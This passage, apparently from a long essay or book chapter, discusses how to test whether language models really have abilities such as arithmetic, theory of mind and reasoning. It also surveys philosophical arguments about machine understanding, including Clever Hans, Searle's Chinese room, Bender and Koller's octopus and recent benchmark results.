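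People have similar weaknesses. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two" without noticing that the story is about Noah. Grzankowski and colleagues use this example to argue that a predictable error needn't mean a missing ability. McCoy and colleagues suspect that humans are less affected than language models because working memory and explicit reasoning let them apply one procedure to many versions of a task. They didn't test this, and o1's results on rare tasks suggest that a written chain of thought can provide some of the same benefit.

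The objective also doesn't explain large differences between models. Claude 3 and GPT-4 were both trained on next-token prediction, and both were most accurate at a shift of 13. But Claude 3 also decoded some of the rare shifts well, including ones on which GPT-4 scored below 3 per cent.

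## How should an ability be tested?

A right answer is weak evidence of an ability if the system could easily have got it some other way. It may have stored the answer in training, used a shortcut that works on familiar cases, or picked up help from the test itself. A tester can separate these possibilities in five steps:

1. Name the ability, including the class of tasks and the conditions.
2. Name the simplest rival explanation for success, such as recall, a shortcut or help from the test.
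3. Find cases where the ability and the rival predict different results.
4. Test enough of those cases to make luck unlikely.
5. Vary features that shouldn't matter, such as the wording, and see whether the results hold.

If the system passes, the tester goes back to step 2 with the next rival method. Researchers can also look for the rival method inside the network, but these five steps work even when a company keeps the weights secret.

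### Ten-digit addition

Suppose someone claims that a model can add any two ten-digit numbers without a calculator. There are 9 billion ten-digit numbers, so there are about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs. A training text of 100 trillion tokens with a different sum at every token would cover only one pair in 810,000. If the tester draws pairs at random, the model can't have stored more than a tiny fraction of the answers.

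Shortcuts are harder to rule out. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the sum with a correct last digit. Random pairs of ten-digit numbers would expose that method, because it would get the first few digits and the last one right but the middle ones wrong.

They would hardly expose a network that adds column by column but looks only three columns to the right for a carry. If the digits in the neighbouring column sum to 10 or more, a carry arrives, and if they sum to 8 or less, none does. If they sum to exactly 9, the answer depends on the column after that. Suppose the network assumes there is no carry whenever all three columns sum to 9. Two random digits sum to 9 only one time in ten, so this network gets about 997 of every 1,000 random sums right. But consider

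$$4{,}444{,}444{,}447+5{,}555{,}555{,}555=10{,}000{,}000{,}002$$

Here a carry from the last column has to travel all the way to the left. The network drops the carry after three columns and outputs 9,999,990,002. It makes this kind of mistake whenever a carry has to pass through three or more columns that sum to 9.

The tester should therefore write several hundred sums with long carries. A model with an error rate of 1 per cent has about a 5 per cent chance of getting 300 of them right in a row. Some of the sums should differ from one another in a single digit. If the first number above ends in 4 instead of 7, no column produces a carry and the answer is 9,999,999,999.

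Finally, the tester swaps the two numbers, removes the commas, or puts the sum in a story about two invoices. If the model fails only when the commas are missing, the tester has to narrow the claim to numbers with commas. The test also mustn't give the model a shortcut. If it offers four possible answers that end in different digits, the model can choose correctly by adding only the last column.

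### Clever Hans and Morgan's canon

Animal psychologists had to learn all this early. Bachmann and Nagarajan's cheat is named after Clever Hans, a horse that answered arithmetic questions in Berlin around 1904 by tapping a hoof. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, believed he had taught Hans to calculate. Hans could also answer strangers when von Osten was away, which seemed to rule out a trick.

The psychologist Oskar Pfungst suspected that the horse was watching the questioner. To test this on addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so nobody present knew the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, compared with 29 of 31 when the questioners knew the answer. He couldn't add, but he could read tiny movements. Pfungst found that people leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof and straightened up, without noticing it, when the taps reached the right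 number.

People can give a chatbot the same kind of help. A user who asks "are you sure?" only after wrong answers is telling the model when to change its answer and when to keep it.

In 1894, the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed his canon, the rule of starting with the less sophisticated explanation. Morgan's terrier, Tony, could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had watched him put his head between the railings in many places until he happened to lift the latch, and then take less and less time to find the right spot. A visitor who hadn't seen this might have thought that Tony understood latches.

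Critics of the canon object that it favours one answer before anyone has done the experiment. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, quote the philosopher Elliott Sober's reply that "the only prophylactic we need is empiricism". The primatologist Frans de Waal called the opposite of anthropomorphism "anthropodenial", which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as missing or dismissing a capacity because it doesn't look human. Cameron Buckner added "anthropofabulation", which means judging other species against an inflated picture of ourselves. According to *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), people do this when they expect near-perfect grammar from a network but overlook human speakers' mistakes.

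Morgan later wrote that the canon doesn't exclude a higher explanation if we have independent evidence that the animal has the higher faculty. Read this way, the canon is good advice about which rival explanation to test first, but it can't replace the test. It is also unclear what counts as "lower" in a language model. A table of every ten-digit sum is a simple idea, but it would need vastly more storage than a procedure for carrying digits.

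### Failure without incapacity

The canon guards against giving a system too much credit for success, but a tester can also wrongly conclude from a failure that the system lacks an ability. Millière and Rathkopf start by distinguishing performance from competence, which is what a system could do under ideal conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or perform badly despite being competent because of anxiety. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers readily accept that models may succeed without competence but seldom consider that they may fail despite having it.

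They call this mistake auxiliary oversight because it treats every failure as a lack of the ability, when something outside the ability may have caused it. One such cause is an extra demand in the test. Hu and Frank tested whether models could tell "every child has studied" from "every child have studied". The models often did worse when asked which sentence was better than when Hu and Frank compared the probabilities the models gave to the two sentences. Answering questions about grammar is a separate skill from following grammar rules. *Agentic Large Language Models* points out that, for the same reason, a base model may be unable to answer a false-belief test in the required format and still give the right completion a higher probability than the wrong one.

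Extra demands also distort comparisons with people. Lakretz and others found that humans beat language models at matching verbs to their subjects in sentences with nested clauses. Andrew Lampinen noticed that the humans had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the test sentences. When he put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the humans or better, even on deeper nesting than the humans had faced.

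A network can also fail because it does too little computation. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing before it answers. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who needed larger jars for homemade lamps because the ____ were too big. It ranked "jars" first after a few repetitions and "glow sticks", the right answer, first after more, although its weights had not changed. A third cause of failure is interference between methods. Nanda and colleagues' network had already formed its circular method of addition, but stored answers still caused errors on new pairs.

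These explanations need evidence. Hu and Frank removed the extra demand, and scores often rose. Lampinen did much the same. A dispute about analogies is less settled. Webb and colleagues found that language models could solve letter puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, and the scores fell. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions, which models do badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter. That is plausible, but counting along an alphabet is part of solving the puzzle by any obvious method, and a model that can use Python is a different system from one that can't. The reply therefore supports only the narrower claim that the model can find the analogy when a tool does the counting.

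Millière and Rathkopf also warn against what they call mechanistic chauvinism, which means discounting a model's success because its method differs from ours, as someone might do with Claude 3.5 Haiku's rules of thumb. They don't excuse every method, since a giant table of memorised sums would fail on new sums. A method should be judged by how far it extends, which the long carries test.

A critic may answer that human thought is the right standard, because humans are our only undisputed example of thinking in language and the models learned from human text. Millière and Rathkopf accept human thought as a starting point but, like Hussain and colleagues, object to definitions that only a human could meet.

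### The argument from fragile performance

Many critics rest their case on tests in which a small change makes a model fail. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to a student who does well on her own tutor's arithmetic tests and no better than chance on other teachers' tests. The tutor begins to suspect cheating, or that he has been reusing questions. They set out the argument in three steps:

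1. If a model has capability C, it should perform robustly on any type of task for which C is enough.
2. The model fails on some task of that type.
3. We should therefore lower our confidence that it has C, because C is no longer the best explanation of its successes.

This argument is much better than "it is just matrix multiplication" because it depends on what the model does. It also lowers our confidence that the model has the capability without ruling it out.

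Grzankowski and colleagues argue that the failure may have a better explanation than a missing capability, including the kinds that Millière and Rathkopf describe. It may also resemble a human bias, like the one behind the question about Moses and the Ark. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon about to operate on his injured son says "that boy is my son". The intended answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Language models gave this answer even when the story was changed so that the mother died instead, or so that the surgeon was explicitly a man. Grzankowski and colleagues suggest that the models, like people asked about Moses, matched the question too quickly to an answer they had learned.

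It is also unclear how new a question has to be. If a tester changes only the names in a familiar story, a model may still be relying on the original. A very different story adds demands beyond the ability being tested. People's results also depend on how familiar a problem looks.

The last difficulty Grzankowski and colleagues raise is how finely to define the capability. People tend to feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts their beliefs. If that discomfort is part of what a belief is, a system without it has no beliefs, but on a looser definition even a chess computer might have them. This problem is serious for beliefs but less so for capabilities, because we can define a capability by the task.

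A single failure is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, since people also sometimes fail at tasks they can do. A pattern of failures is much stronger evidence. For example, if a model gets a sum wrong whenever a carry passes through three columns, and hardly ever otherwise, limited lookahead explains the results much better than a general ability to add with occasional lapses.

### False beliefs and a transparent bag

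Keller and Eisenmann describe how researchers examined several rival explanations of success on false-belief tests like the Sally-Anne test. GPT-4 matched humans on published tests, but its training text had probably included them. To rule out recall, Michal Kosinski had an assistant who didn't know the hypothesis write 40 new stories, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. On another group's new set of tests, GPT-4 did better than chance but scored about 10 percentage points below humans on every task.

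Even when the stories are new, a model can pass by always giving the answer that such stories usually have. In one well-known story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and can't see inside, so she believes it contains chocolate. A model can get this right by repeating the label. In 2023 Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so the character can see the popcorn and repeating the label gives the wrong answer. GPT-3.5 passed many of the original tests but failed the altered ones, and Ullman concluded that it probably had no theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what others believe.

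Pi and colleagues replied in 2025 that many of these errors come from poor knowledge of the physical world. A model trained only on text has no experience of seeing through a transparent bag, for example. When they stated how such details affect what the character can see, many of the errors disappeared.

Their reply identifies a missing step and shows that supplying it helps. But a sentence about what the character can see also brings the story much closer to stating the answer. A fair test would state the physical facts just as explicitly in stories where the character still has a false belief, for instance because she never looks at the transparent bag. A model that tracks beliefs would then answer "chocolate", while one that merely follows the hint would answer "popcorn".

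Whichever explanation is right, GPT-3.5 couldn't reliably do the altered task as Ullman wrote it. The explanations have different implications for what else it could do. If Pi and colleagues are right, the model should have done better on new stories in which nothing depends on seeing through a surface. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, so its failures are weak evidence of whether later models would make the same mistakes.

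### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. In one of these, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A stack of $n$ discs takes at least $2^n-1$ moves, and the models had to list every move.

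Reasoning models beat their ordinary counterparts on medium-sized puzzles, but the accuracy of both fell to zero on large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy dropped sharply at around eight discs. As the puzzles neared the size at which the reasoning models failed, the models wrote less reasoning, although they had tokens left. Giving them the solution procedure hardly helped. The Apple researchers took these results as evidence of a basic limit on general reasoning.

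Within days, Alex Lawsen published a reply called *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, with the Claude Opus model listed as co-author. It blamed the Tower of Hanoi failures on the limit on output length. It also pointed out that the river-crossing puzzles, where pairs of people have to cross by boat, have no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three. The researchers had counted these cases as failures. Lawsen also reported that models did well when asked for a short program that prints the moves. He later called the reply a joke that had got out of hand and admitted that it contained errors, but the point about unsolvable puzzles was correct.

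The point about length can be checked roughly. Suppose each move takes 10 tokens, with a limit of 64,000 tokens, and suppose for comparison that the model gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time, independently:

| Discs | Moves | Tokens for the list | Chance of a perfect list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | practically zero |

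The answer for 15 discs doesn't fit within the limit, so a score of zero there is meaningless. The answer for eight discs fits easily, even if the model writes it out several times while reasoning, so the limit alone can't explain that failure. A steady rate of small errors might. At 99 per cent accuracy per move, the chance of a perfect list of 255 moves is only 8 per cent. In that case, the model would fail because the task is long enough for small errors to ruin the answer, not because its reasoning suddenly collapses.

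Small slips don't explain every failure either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the Tower of Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31 moves, but failed a river crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11. The Apple researchers suggested that solutions to the larger river crossings are rare on the web, which would fit GPT-4's worse performance on rare tasks.

Later in 2025, Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the study with corrections. Models solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed. They still had difficulty with the Tower of Hanoi at about eight discs, even when the researchers let them work in stages. The test therefore caused the most dramatic failures on river crossings, but the models had real difficulty with the Tower of Hanoi.

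Writing a program that solves the puzzle and listing the moves by hand are different abilities. Writing the program shows that a model can state the procedure, which may be well known from its training text, while listing the moves shows whether it can follow the procedure for hundreds of steps. A programmer may be able to write the program and still make a slip when working through the moves. Apple's paper tested whether models could list the moves and drew a conclusion about reasoning in general, and Lawsen's reply answered it with evidence about writing the program.

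### Which system has the capability?

The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin have tried to define what it means for a model to have a capability. They imagine Kevin, who can supposedly tell Ming vases from forgeries. One right answer could be luck, so he must be reliable. If he fails in a dark room, he may still have the ability. But he doesn't have it if he sorts a collection correctly by picking out the most worn vases, which happen to be the forgeries.

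To cover all three cases, they propose that a model can do a task if there are some background conditions under which its output reliably succeeds whenever the best explanation of that output is that it is directed at the task. "Directed at the task" replaces "trying", the word we would use for a person, and doesn't imply that the model has a will.

One suggested test of an ability uses two kinds of change to the prompt. A model that is adding 23 and 34 should change its answer when 23 becomes 24, and keep it when "what is" becomes "what is the sum of". If the prompt begins with "Whatever I ask, output 57", the model answers 57, which is the right sum, but it also answers 57 when the numbers change. Its correct answer is no evidence that it is adding, because it is following the instruction.

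The "whenever" clause also covers refusals. A chatbot that declines to write a fraudulent email hasn't tried to write one, so the refusal is no evidence that it can't. But someone defending a model's ability could dismiss every failure by claiming that the model wasn't trying. Harding and Sharadin therefore want testers to decide in advance what counts as trying, and they trust the result less when few outputs meet that criterion. They also admit that the two kinds of change don't suit every task, since in translation, for example, almost any change to the input should change the output.

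Their phrase "some background conditions" lets a model count as capable even if only one carefully chosen prompt works. That matters to someone worried about misuse, but it helps little if an ordinary user doesn't know the prompt. For most purposes, it is safer to include the conditions in the claim. Lin recommends always stating the software around the model, its tools and the method for choosing tokens.

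A result from September 2026 shows how much this can matter. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, in which the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for OpenAI's model on two harnesses, the programs that pass the game to the model and its moves back. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories so that it can reuse earlier work. The scores, in per cent, were:

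| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

The headline figures of 62.7 and 99.9 come from different levels of effort. When both are set to "high", the gap widens to 45 points. More effort helped a lot on the Standard harness but made almost no difference on the other, perhaps because a model that keeps its earlier reasoning doesn't have to repeat it.

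The headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, claims more than these numbers support, because the high score came from the model and the harness together. A harness that only preserves reasoning can't play a game by itself. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the score of OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol also rose, from 7.8 to 38.3 per cent, when it kept its reasoning and condensed old context. The settings may have differed from those in Astra's test, but similar help left Sol far below 99.9 per cent.

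Whether the help is fair depends on what it contains. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, told critics that testers may not use a harness that was built for the benchmark or contains knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that every customer can use, if testers report them and the cost. This rule is sensible because a person who plays one of these games remembers why she made her last move, so a test that discards the model's reasoning adds a handicap. The Standard harness is still useful for comparing models under the same conditions.

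Neither score is enough to answer the question in step 5. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls the system impressive but says nobody yet knows how robustly it can model unfamiliar environments. A first test could use new games that keep the original rules but change the colours, or keep the original look but change the rules.

### Problems that nobody had solved

The strongest protection against recall is a question that has no known answer. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of them. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*, a benchmark that Epoch AI published in September 2026, uses 68 problems that were still open in August. Thomas Bloom chose them for interest and difficulty from 652 open problems on a website devoted to Erdős's questions.

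A system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The computer can therefore mark an answer that nobody knew beforehand, and it rejects a persuasive argument with a gap. People still have to make sure that the Lean statement means the same as the original problem, because the computer checks only the formal version.

Each of five AI systems had a budget of $300 per problem and no human help. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3 per cent), and the others solved none. The two solutions are strong evidence that Astra can sometimes do mathematics that mathematicians had not done. We can conclude little from its 66 failures, because people had failed to solve the problems too, and a system that fails with $300 might succeed with $3,000. Bloom chose hard problems, so 3 per cent isn't an estimate of how many of the 652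 Astra could solve.

Individual successes had already made news. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim in algebra, and said it had been found with Claude Fable 5. But the mathematician Terence Tao pointed out in a 2026 lecture that people announce the successes and not the failures, so we don't know how many attempts were made. We usually don't know the cost either, or how much a human expert guided the work. Testing on a fixed list of problems with a fixed budget deals with all three issues.

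Testing a system on open problems doesn't fully deal with recall, as Adamczewski and Bloom admit. A problem can be "open" on a website because its editor hasn't come across the solution. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems, and Bloom replied that it had found existing papers he didn't know about. Searching the literature that well is useful, but it's a different ability from proving something new. There are also many cases between copying a forgotten proof and inventing a method, in which a system combines known results in a way nobody had tried. Adamczewski and Bloom note that this can be legitimate research, and that it can be hard to judge where a particular solution falls.

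## If the ability is real, what can a critic still deny?

GPT-6 Astra solved two of Erdős's open problems, and a computer checked both proofs. A critic can accept this and still deny that Astra understood the problems, meant anything by its symbols, or experienced anything while writing them.

Enough successes on a fair test refute the claim that a network can't do a task, but they don't refute the claim that it does the task without understanding it, because a critic who says this already accepts that the network succeeds. Many people who say "it's just matrix multiplication" mean the second claim, and some switch from one claim to the other without noticing. The philosophical arguments they draw on differ in whether they predict that a machine will fail at anything.

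### Leibniz's mill

In the *Monadology* (1714), the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz imagines a machine whose structure makes it think, feel and perceive. He argues that if we enlarged it in proportion until we could walk into it, as into a mill, we would find only parts pushing one another and nothing that explained a perception. He concludes that perception must belong to something without parts.

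A walk through an enlarged half adder would likewise show only gates switching on and off, but we could follow the wires and fully explain why the circuit has to output 10 for 1 + 1. Leibniz knew that machines could do arithmetic, since he had designed one and shown a model to the Royal Society in 1673. He denied, however, that this kind of explanation could ever account for perception. Even after a complete description of the mill, we can apparently still ask why it experiences anything.

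So the argument doesn't predict failure at any task. It also applies to brains, as Leibniz intended, so a critic who believes that brains produce experience can't use it against computers alone. One reply is that we would also miss the addition if we looked at one gate at a time. This shows that perception could be present even if we can't find it among the parts, but it doesn't explain how the parts could produce perception.

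### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), John Searle imagines a man who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with a rulebook in English. People pass in questions written in Chinese. He matches the shapes of the symbols against the rules and passes out other symbols. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. Searle argues that a computer running those rules as a program has nothing the man lacks, so running a program isn't enough for understanding.

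According to the systems reply, the man is only one component, like a computer's processor, and the whole system of man, rulebook and notes understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know what any of the symbols meant.

This answer assumes that if the man doesn't understand, no procedure he carries out can understand either. Suppose a child memorises the rules of the adding circuit as a game with black and white counters. She can turn the counters for 47 and 38 into those for 85 without knowing they stand for numbers, but the procedure is still addition. Searle later argued that a process counts as computation only because someone interprets it that way, whereas understanding doesn't depend on an observer. The dispute is therefore about whether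 carrying out the right procedure can produce understanding, and the story of the room can't settle that.

Our intuition about a man with a book may also be a poor guide to a process as large as a neural network's. A model with 100 billion parameters needs roughly 100 billion multiplications for each token. At one multiplication a second, the man would take about 3,200 years to produce the first token.

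Searle assumes from the start that the Chinese room's answers are perfect, so no test of ability can count against his argument. The room's legal advice could be sound even if nothing in the room understood it.

### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, make a riskier argument. (NLU is natural language understanding.) They define meaning as a relation between expressions and something outside language, above all what speakers intend to communicate:

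$$M\subseteq E\times I$$

Here $E$ is the set of expressions, $I$ the set of intentions, and $M$ the set of matching expression-intention pairs. Understanding an expression means working out the intention behind it. Text contains only the expressions, so they argue that a system trained on text alone cannot learn $M$.

In their story, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and message each other through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns to predict B's replies, then cuts the cable and poses as B. The octopus manages small talk, and when A describes how to build a coconut catapult, it can answer "Cool idea, great job!" because B often replied that way to similar messages. But when a bear attacks and A asks how to make a weapon from sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never connected the words "bear" or "stick" with anything in the world.

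Unlike Searle, Bender and Koller claim that such a system would fail a sensitive enough test. They tried the bear question on GPT-2, and one of its five continuations contained advice to punch the bear and run to the store. When they gave it "Three plus five equals", its answers included seven, six and ten. They wrote that this sum was beyond GPT-2, and argued that it was beyond "any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text.

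The paper's prediction about arithmetic was wrong. In May 2020, weeks before the paper was presented, OpenAI described GPT-3, a pure language model in this sense. Its largest version got most three-digit additions right. The blog post *Imitating Imitation* notes that OpenAI's researchers looked for 2,000 three-digit subtraction questions in the training data and found only two, so copying can't explain its performance.

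Bender and Koller could reply that the training text contained more than form. They accept this for Java code, because programmers publish unit tests, which give an input and the expected output. A learner that could recognise these tests could partly connect the code to what it does. By the same standard, "3 + 5 = 8" is a unit test for addition. If such lines count as more than form, the internet isn't pure form and the argument doesn't apply to models trained on it. Otherwise, form was enough to learn to add.

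Bender and Koller also argue that an octopus without meaning would have to memorise infinitely many replies, because people always have new things to say. But a general procedure can handle new inputs without a memorised reply for each one. Nanda and colleagues' network learned to add pairs of numbers it had never seen, although nobody had shown it what the numbers stood for.

The usable advice today's assistants give about bears is a poor test of the argument, because their training text includes pages on bear safety, which the octopus never saw. Many assistants also learn from human feedback and captioned pictures, and Bender and Koller accept that such information can connect words with the world. Their argument therefore covers pure language models but not most of the systems people use now.

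They also propose two stricter tests. In the first, a model trained on code with no inputs or outputs has to run Java programs. In the second, a model trained on text and photographs with no link between them has to answer questions about dogs in a photograph. Commercial models don't learn under either restriction, so their success with programs and pictures isn't a refutation.

Othello-GPT, which reconstructed the board from lists of moves alone, comes closer. So, at least in a small world with strict rules, a network can learn from form alone about something the form describes. But Othello-GPT couldn't have picked out a real Othello board from the objects on a table, just as the octopus couldn't pick out a coconut. This inability is real, and it follows from Bender and Koller's argument.

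They also discuss translation systems that learn from separate collections of text in two languages. They write that if these systems became as accurate as those trained on translated pairs, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but they would then infer that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. This version of their argument resembles Searle's, and a success no longer counts against it. A critic who adopts it can't also use the argument to predict that language models will fail.

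### When is "believes" the right word?

In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher at Imperial College London, advises readers to remember what a model is being asked to do. When we ask it who first walked on the Moon, we are really asking which words are likely to follow, given the distribution of words in its training text, although "Neil Armstrong" answers both questions. Shanahan accepts "knows" and "believes" as shorthand, but he thinks a bare language model doesn't literally believe anything because it can't check its claims against the world.

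Shanahan accepts that prediction can handle many tasks that require intelligence in people, and he doesn't predict that models will fail. His advice does help us anticipate one weakness. A model with no access to new information can't discover that an answer has gone out of date. A search engine can remedy this, and Shanahan allows that words such as "believes" become more appropriate as a system gains contact with the world. His paraphrase also fits base models better than assistants trained with reinforcement learning.

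Research on what happens inside the networks bears on part of his argument. Keller and Eisenmann describe an experiment in which Bürger and colleagues trained a linear probe on activations from a small Llama 3 model to separate true statements from false ones. The probe classified 94 per cent of new statements correctly. The activations therefore contain information related to truth, whether or not the model uses it.

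Whether this makes the model a believer depends on how belief is defined. Grzankowski and colleagues use an undemanding definition from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, on which a belief is an internal state that has a certain content and plays the usual part in producing behaviour. A model could meet this standard without feeling anything. They treat the result as a real but limited kind of belief, which may lack much of what human belief involves.

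### A history of the wrong kind

A critic who makes an exclusion argument, unlike one who makes a superfluity argument, claims that a mental explanation can't apply to a system because the system lacks something necessary, often the right history. In an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, an ant crawling over sand happens to trace a line that looks like Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and didn't mean to draw anybody, so Putnam concludes that the line by itself doesn't represent him, though somebody could still use it to recognise him in a crowd.

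In their 2021 paper on "stochastic parrots", Bender and three co-authors argue that language models' training never included sharing thoughts with a listener, so their text is not based on communicative intent or on any model of the world or the reader's mind. On this view, readers supply the understanding they find in the text.

Grzankowski and colleagues first reply that the critic has to show that the condition is missing. A model may learn to represent people's intentions by predicting what they write, or during training on human feedback, when its score depends on what people prefer. The critic has to prove that it hasn't. They also reply that even if the condition is missing, the critic has to show that it is necessary. Language models have no bodies, for instance, but cognitive scientists still disagree about whether experience requires a body.

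The first reply establishes only a possibility. A model might win human approval by flattery, without representing much about what people think. The reply is stronger against the claim that language models have no model of the world, because researchers can look for one. They found a representation of the board in Othello-GPT, but they also found that a network could give good taxi directions with a badly distorted internal map of Manhattan. The second reply applies to both sides, because if nobody knows what semantic understanding requires, we can't be confident that language models have it or that they lack it.

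A requirement about a system's history needn't make any difference to its ability. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) imagine an AI therapist that has learned about a patient, Alex, through many conversations. Alex B., whom it has never met, is so similar that conversations with her would have left the system in exactly the same internal state. We may want to say that the system understands Alex but not Alex B., and only its history could justify that distinction. Yet it would respond identically to both women if they typed the same words.

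### Chess and pain

The result of a chess game depends only on the moves and the clock, not on what the system playing it is made of. People can play the same game with wooden pieces, on a screen or by post, and checkmate wins whatever chose the moves. Hardware affects speed and cost, so it can limit which programs are practical.

Behaviour doesn't settle whether someone is in pain, because people can hide pain or fake it. So whether a system feels pain must depend on something besides its outputs. Functionalist philosophers say it depends on how the system's internal states interact with one another and with its inputs and outputs, so silicon could in principle feel pain if its states interacted in the right way. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness may instead depend on being alive.

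Searle pointed out that a simulated rainstorm doesn't get anybody wet. Functionalists answer that a simulated calculation is a calculation. They disagree about whether pain is more like rain or more like arithmetic, and nobody has a test that decides it. So what a system is made of may matter for whether it can feel pain, even though it doesn't matter for whether it can play chess.

The argument that a system can't feel pain because it is built from matrix multiplications depends entirely on the claim that pain requires a body. If engineers used the same multiplications to control a robot, the system would have a body, and the critic would need another objection. Grzankowski and colleagues are much more cautious about attributing consciousness to language models than about attributing beliefs to them.

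Experience could still matter to some abilities. Chen and colleagues suggest that a person may have to feel grief to understand somebody who is grieving. But they also consider the possibility that understanding consists in having the right internal representation, and that feeling is just how we acquire it. If there were no other way to acquire it, a system without feelings should do worse at tasks that depend on it, such as anticipating what will upset a bereaved person, and researchers could test for that.

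### Understanding by which standard?

Chen and colleagues propose replacing "does it understand?" with a question about a particular system, a particular subject and a stated standard. They compare two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP has a table of measured distances. EQUATION uses the formula

$$d=\tfrac{1}{2}gt^2$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. For three seconds, with $g=9.8$, it gives 44.1 metres. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83 per cent right and EQUATION only 76 per cent, because the formula ignores air resistance. Someone who equates understanding with the test score will say that LOOK-UP understands falling better. Someone who looks inside may choose EQUATION, because it represents how distance depends on time.

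They describe two main standards and two further requirements that can be added to either:

| Standard or requirement | What it requires | What bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Good performance, especially on new cases | Tests |
| Internal model | Suitable representations or procedures inside the system | Probes and interventions, with tests as indirect evidence |
| Added: history | The right causal connection with the subject | Training data and where it came from |
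| Added: experience | The relevant feelings | No agreed method of measurement |

A machine can therefore understand something by the ability standard but not by the internal-model standard. For example, the taxi network gave legal directions from a distorted map. The two standards are still related, because the distorted map made the network perform poorly when researchers forced detours. Similarly, LOOK-UP fails when asked about 2.5 seconds if its table lists only whole seconds. A critic who says a model lacks the right representation is often predicting that it will fail on cases nobody has tried yet.

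This framework also accommodates the systems reply to Searle. Chen and colleagues allow the system to be a combination, such as a model and the person prompting it, and don't require any single component to understand. This makes the systems reply coherent, but it doesn't establish that Searle's room meets any particular standard.

Other philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how much an internal model would prove. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that discoveries inside the networks make it increasingly hard to maintain that the networks merely imitate language. They add that the discoveries support this conclusion only when combined with a theory of what understanding is, and they distinguish three levels of understanding. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *Beyond World Models*, draw on cases from the philosophy of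 science to question whether even a good internal simulation of the world would amount to human understanding.

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) proposes that neural networks often achieve systematic understanding, but in fragments that are rarely completely general. The narrow rules that Claude 3.5 Haiku and other models combine to do arithmetic would fit this description.

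### Positions in 2026

*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that much of the disagreement about machine understanding arises because people use different criteria for it, not because they view the evidence differently. It adds that clearer concepts alone won't show whether AI systems reason or generalise.

Keller and Eisenmann think it is premature to rule out understanding in language models. They object to treating cognition as all or nothing, because human abilities also vary by degree and failing one task doesn't show that an ability is entirely absent. This is a good point about understanding as an ability, but it is less clear that experience comes in degrees in the same way. They also report warnings from critics including the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who has cautioned that thinking of a language model as a mind affects how people use it and write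 laws about it. Bender remains a prominent critic, and published *The AI Con* with the sociologist Alex Hanna in 2025.

Early in 2026, a commentary in Nature claimed that language models already have general intelligence, which it defined as sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities, judged by the standard we apply to people. In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) objects that this mistakes intelligent behaviour for intelligence. He blames functionalism, which he describes as the view that a machine is intelligent if it consistently behaves as if it were. That view is closer to behaviourism, since functionalists usually also care about what happens inside the system.

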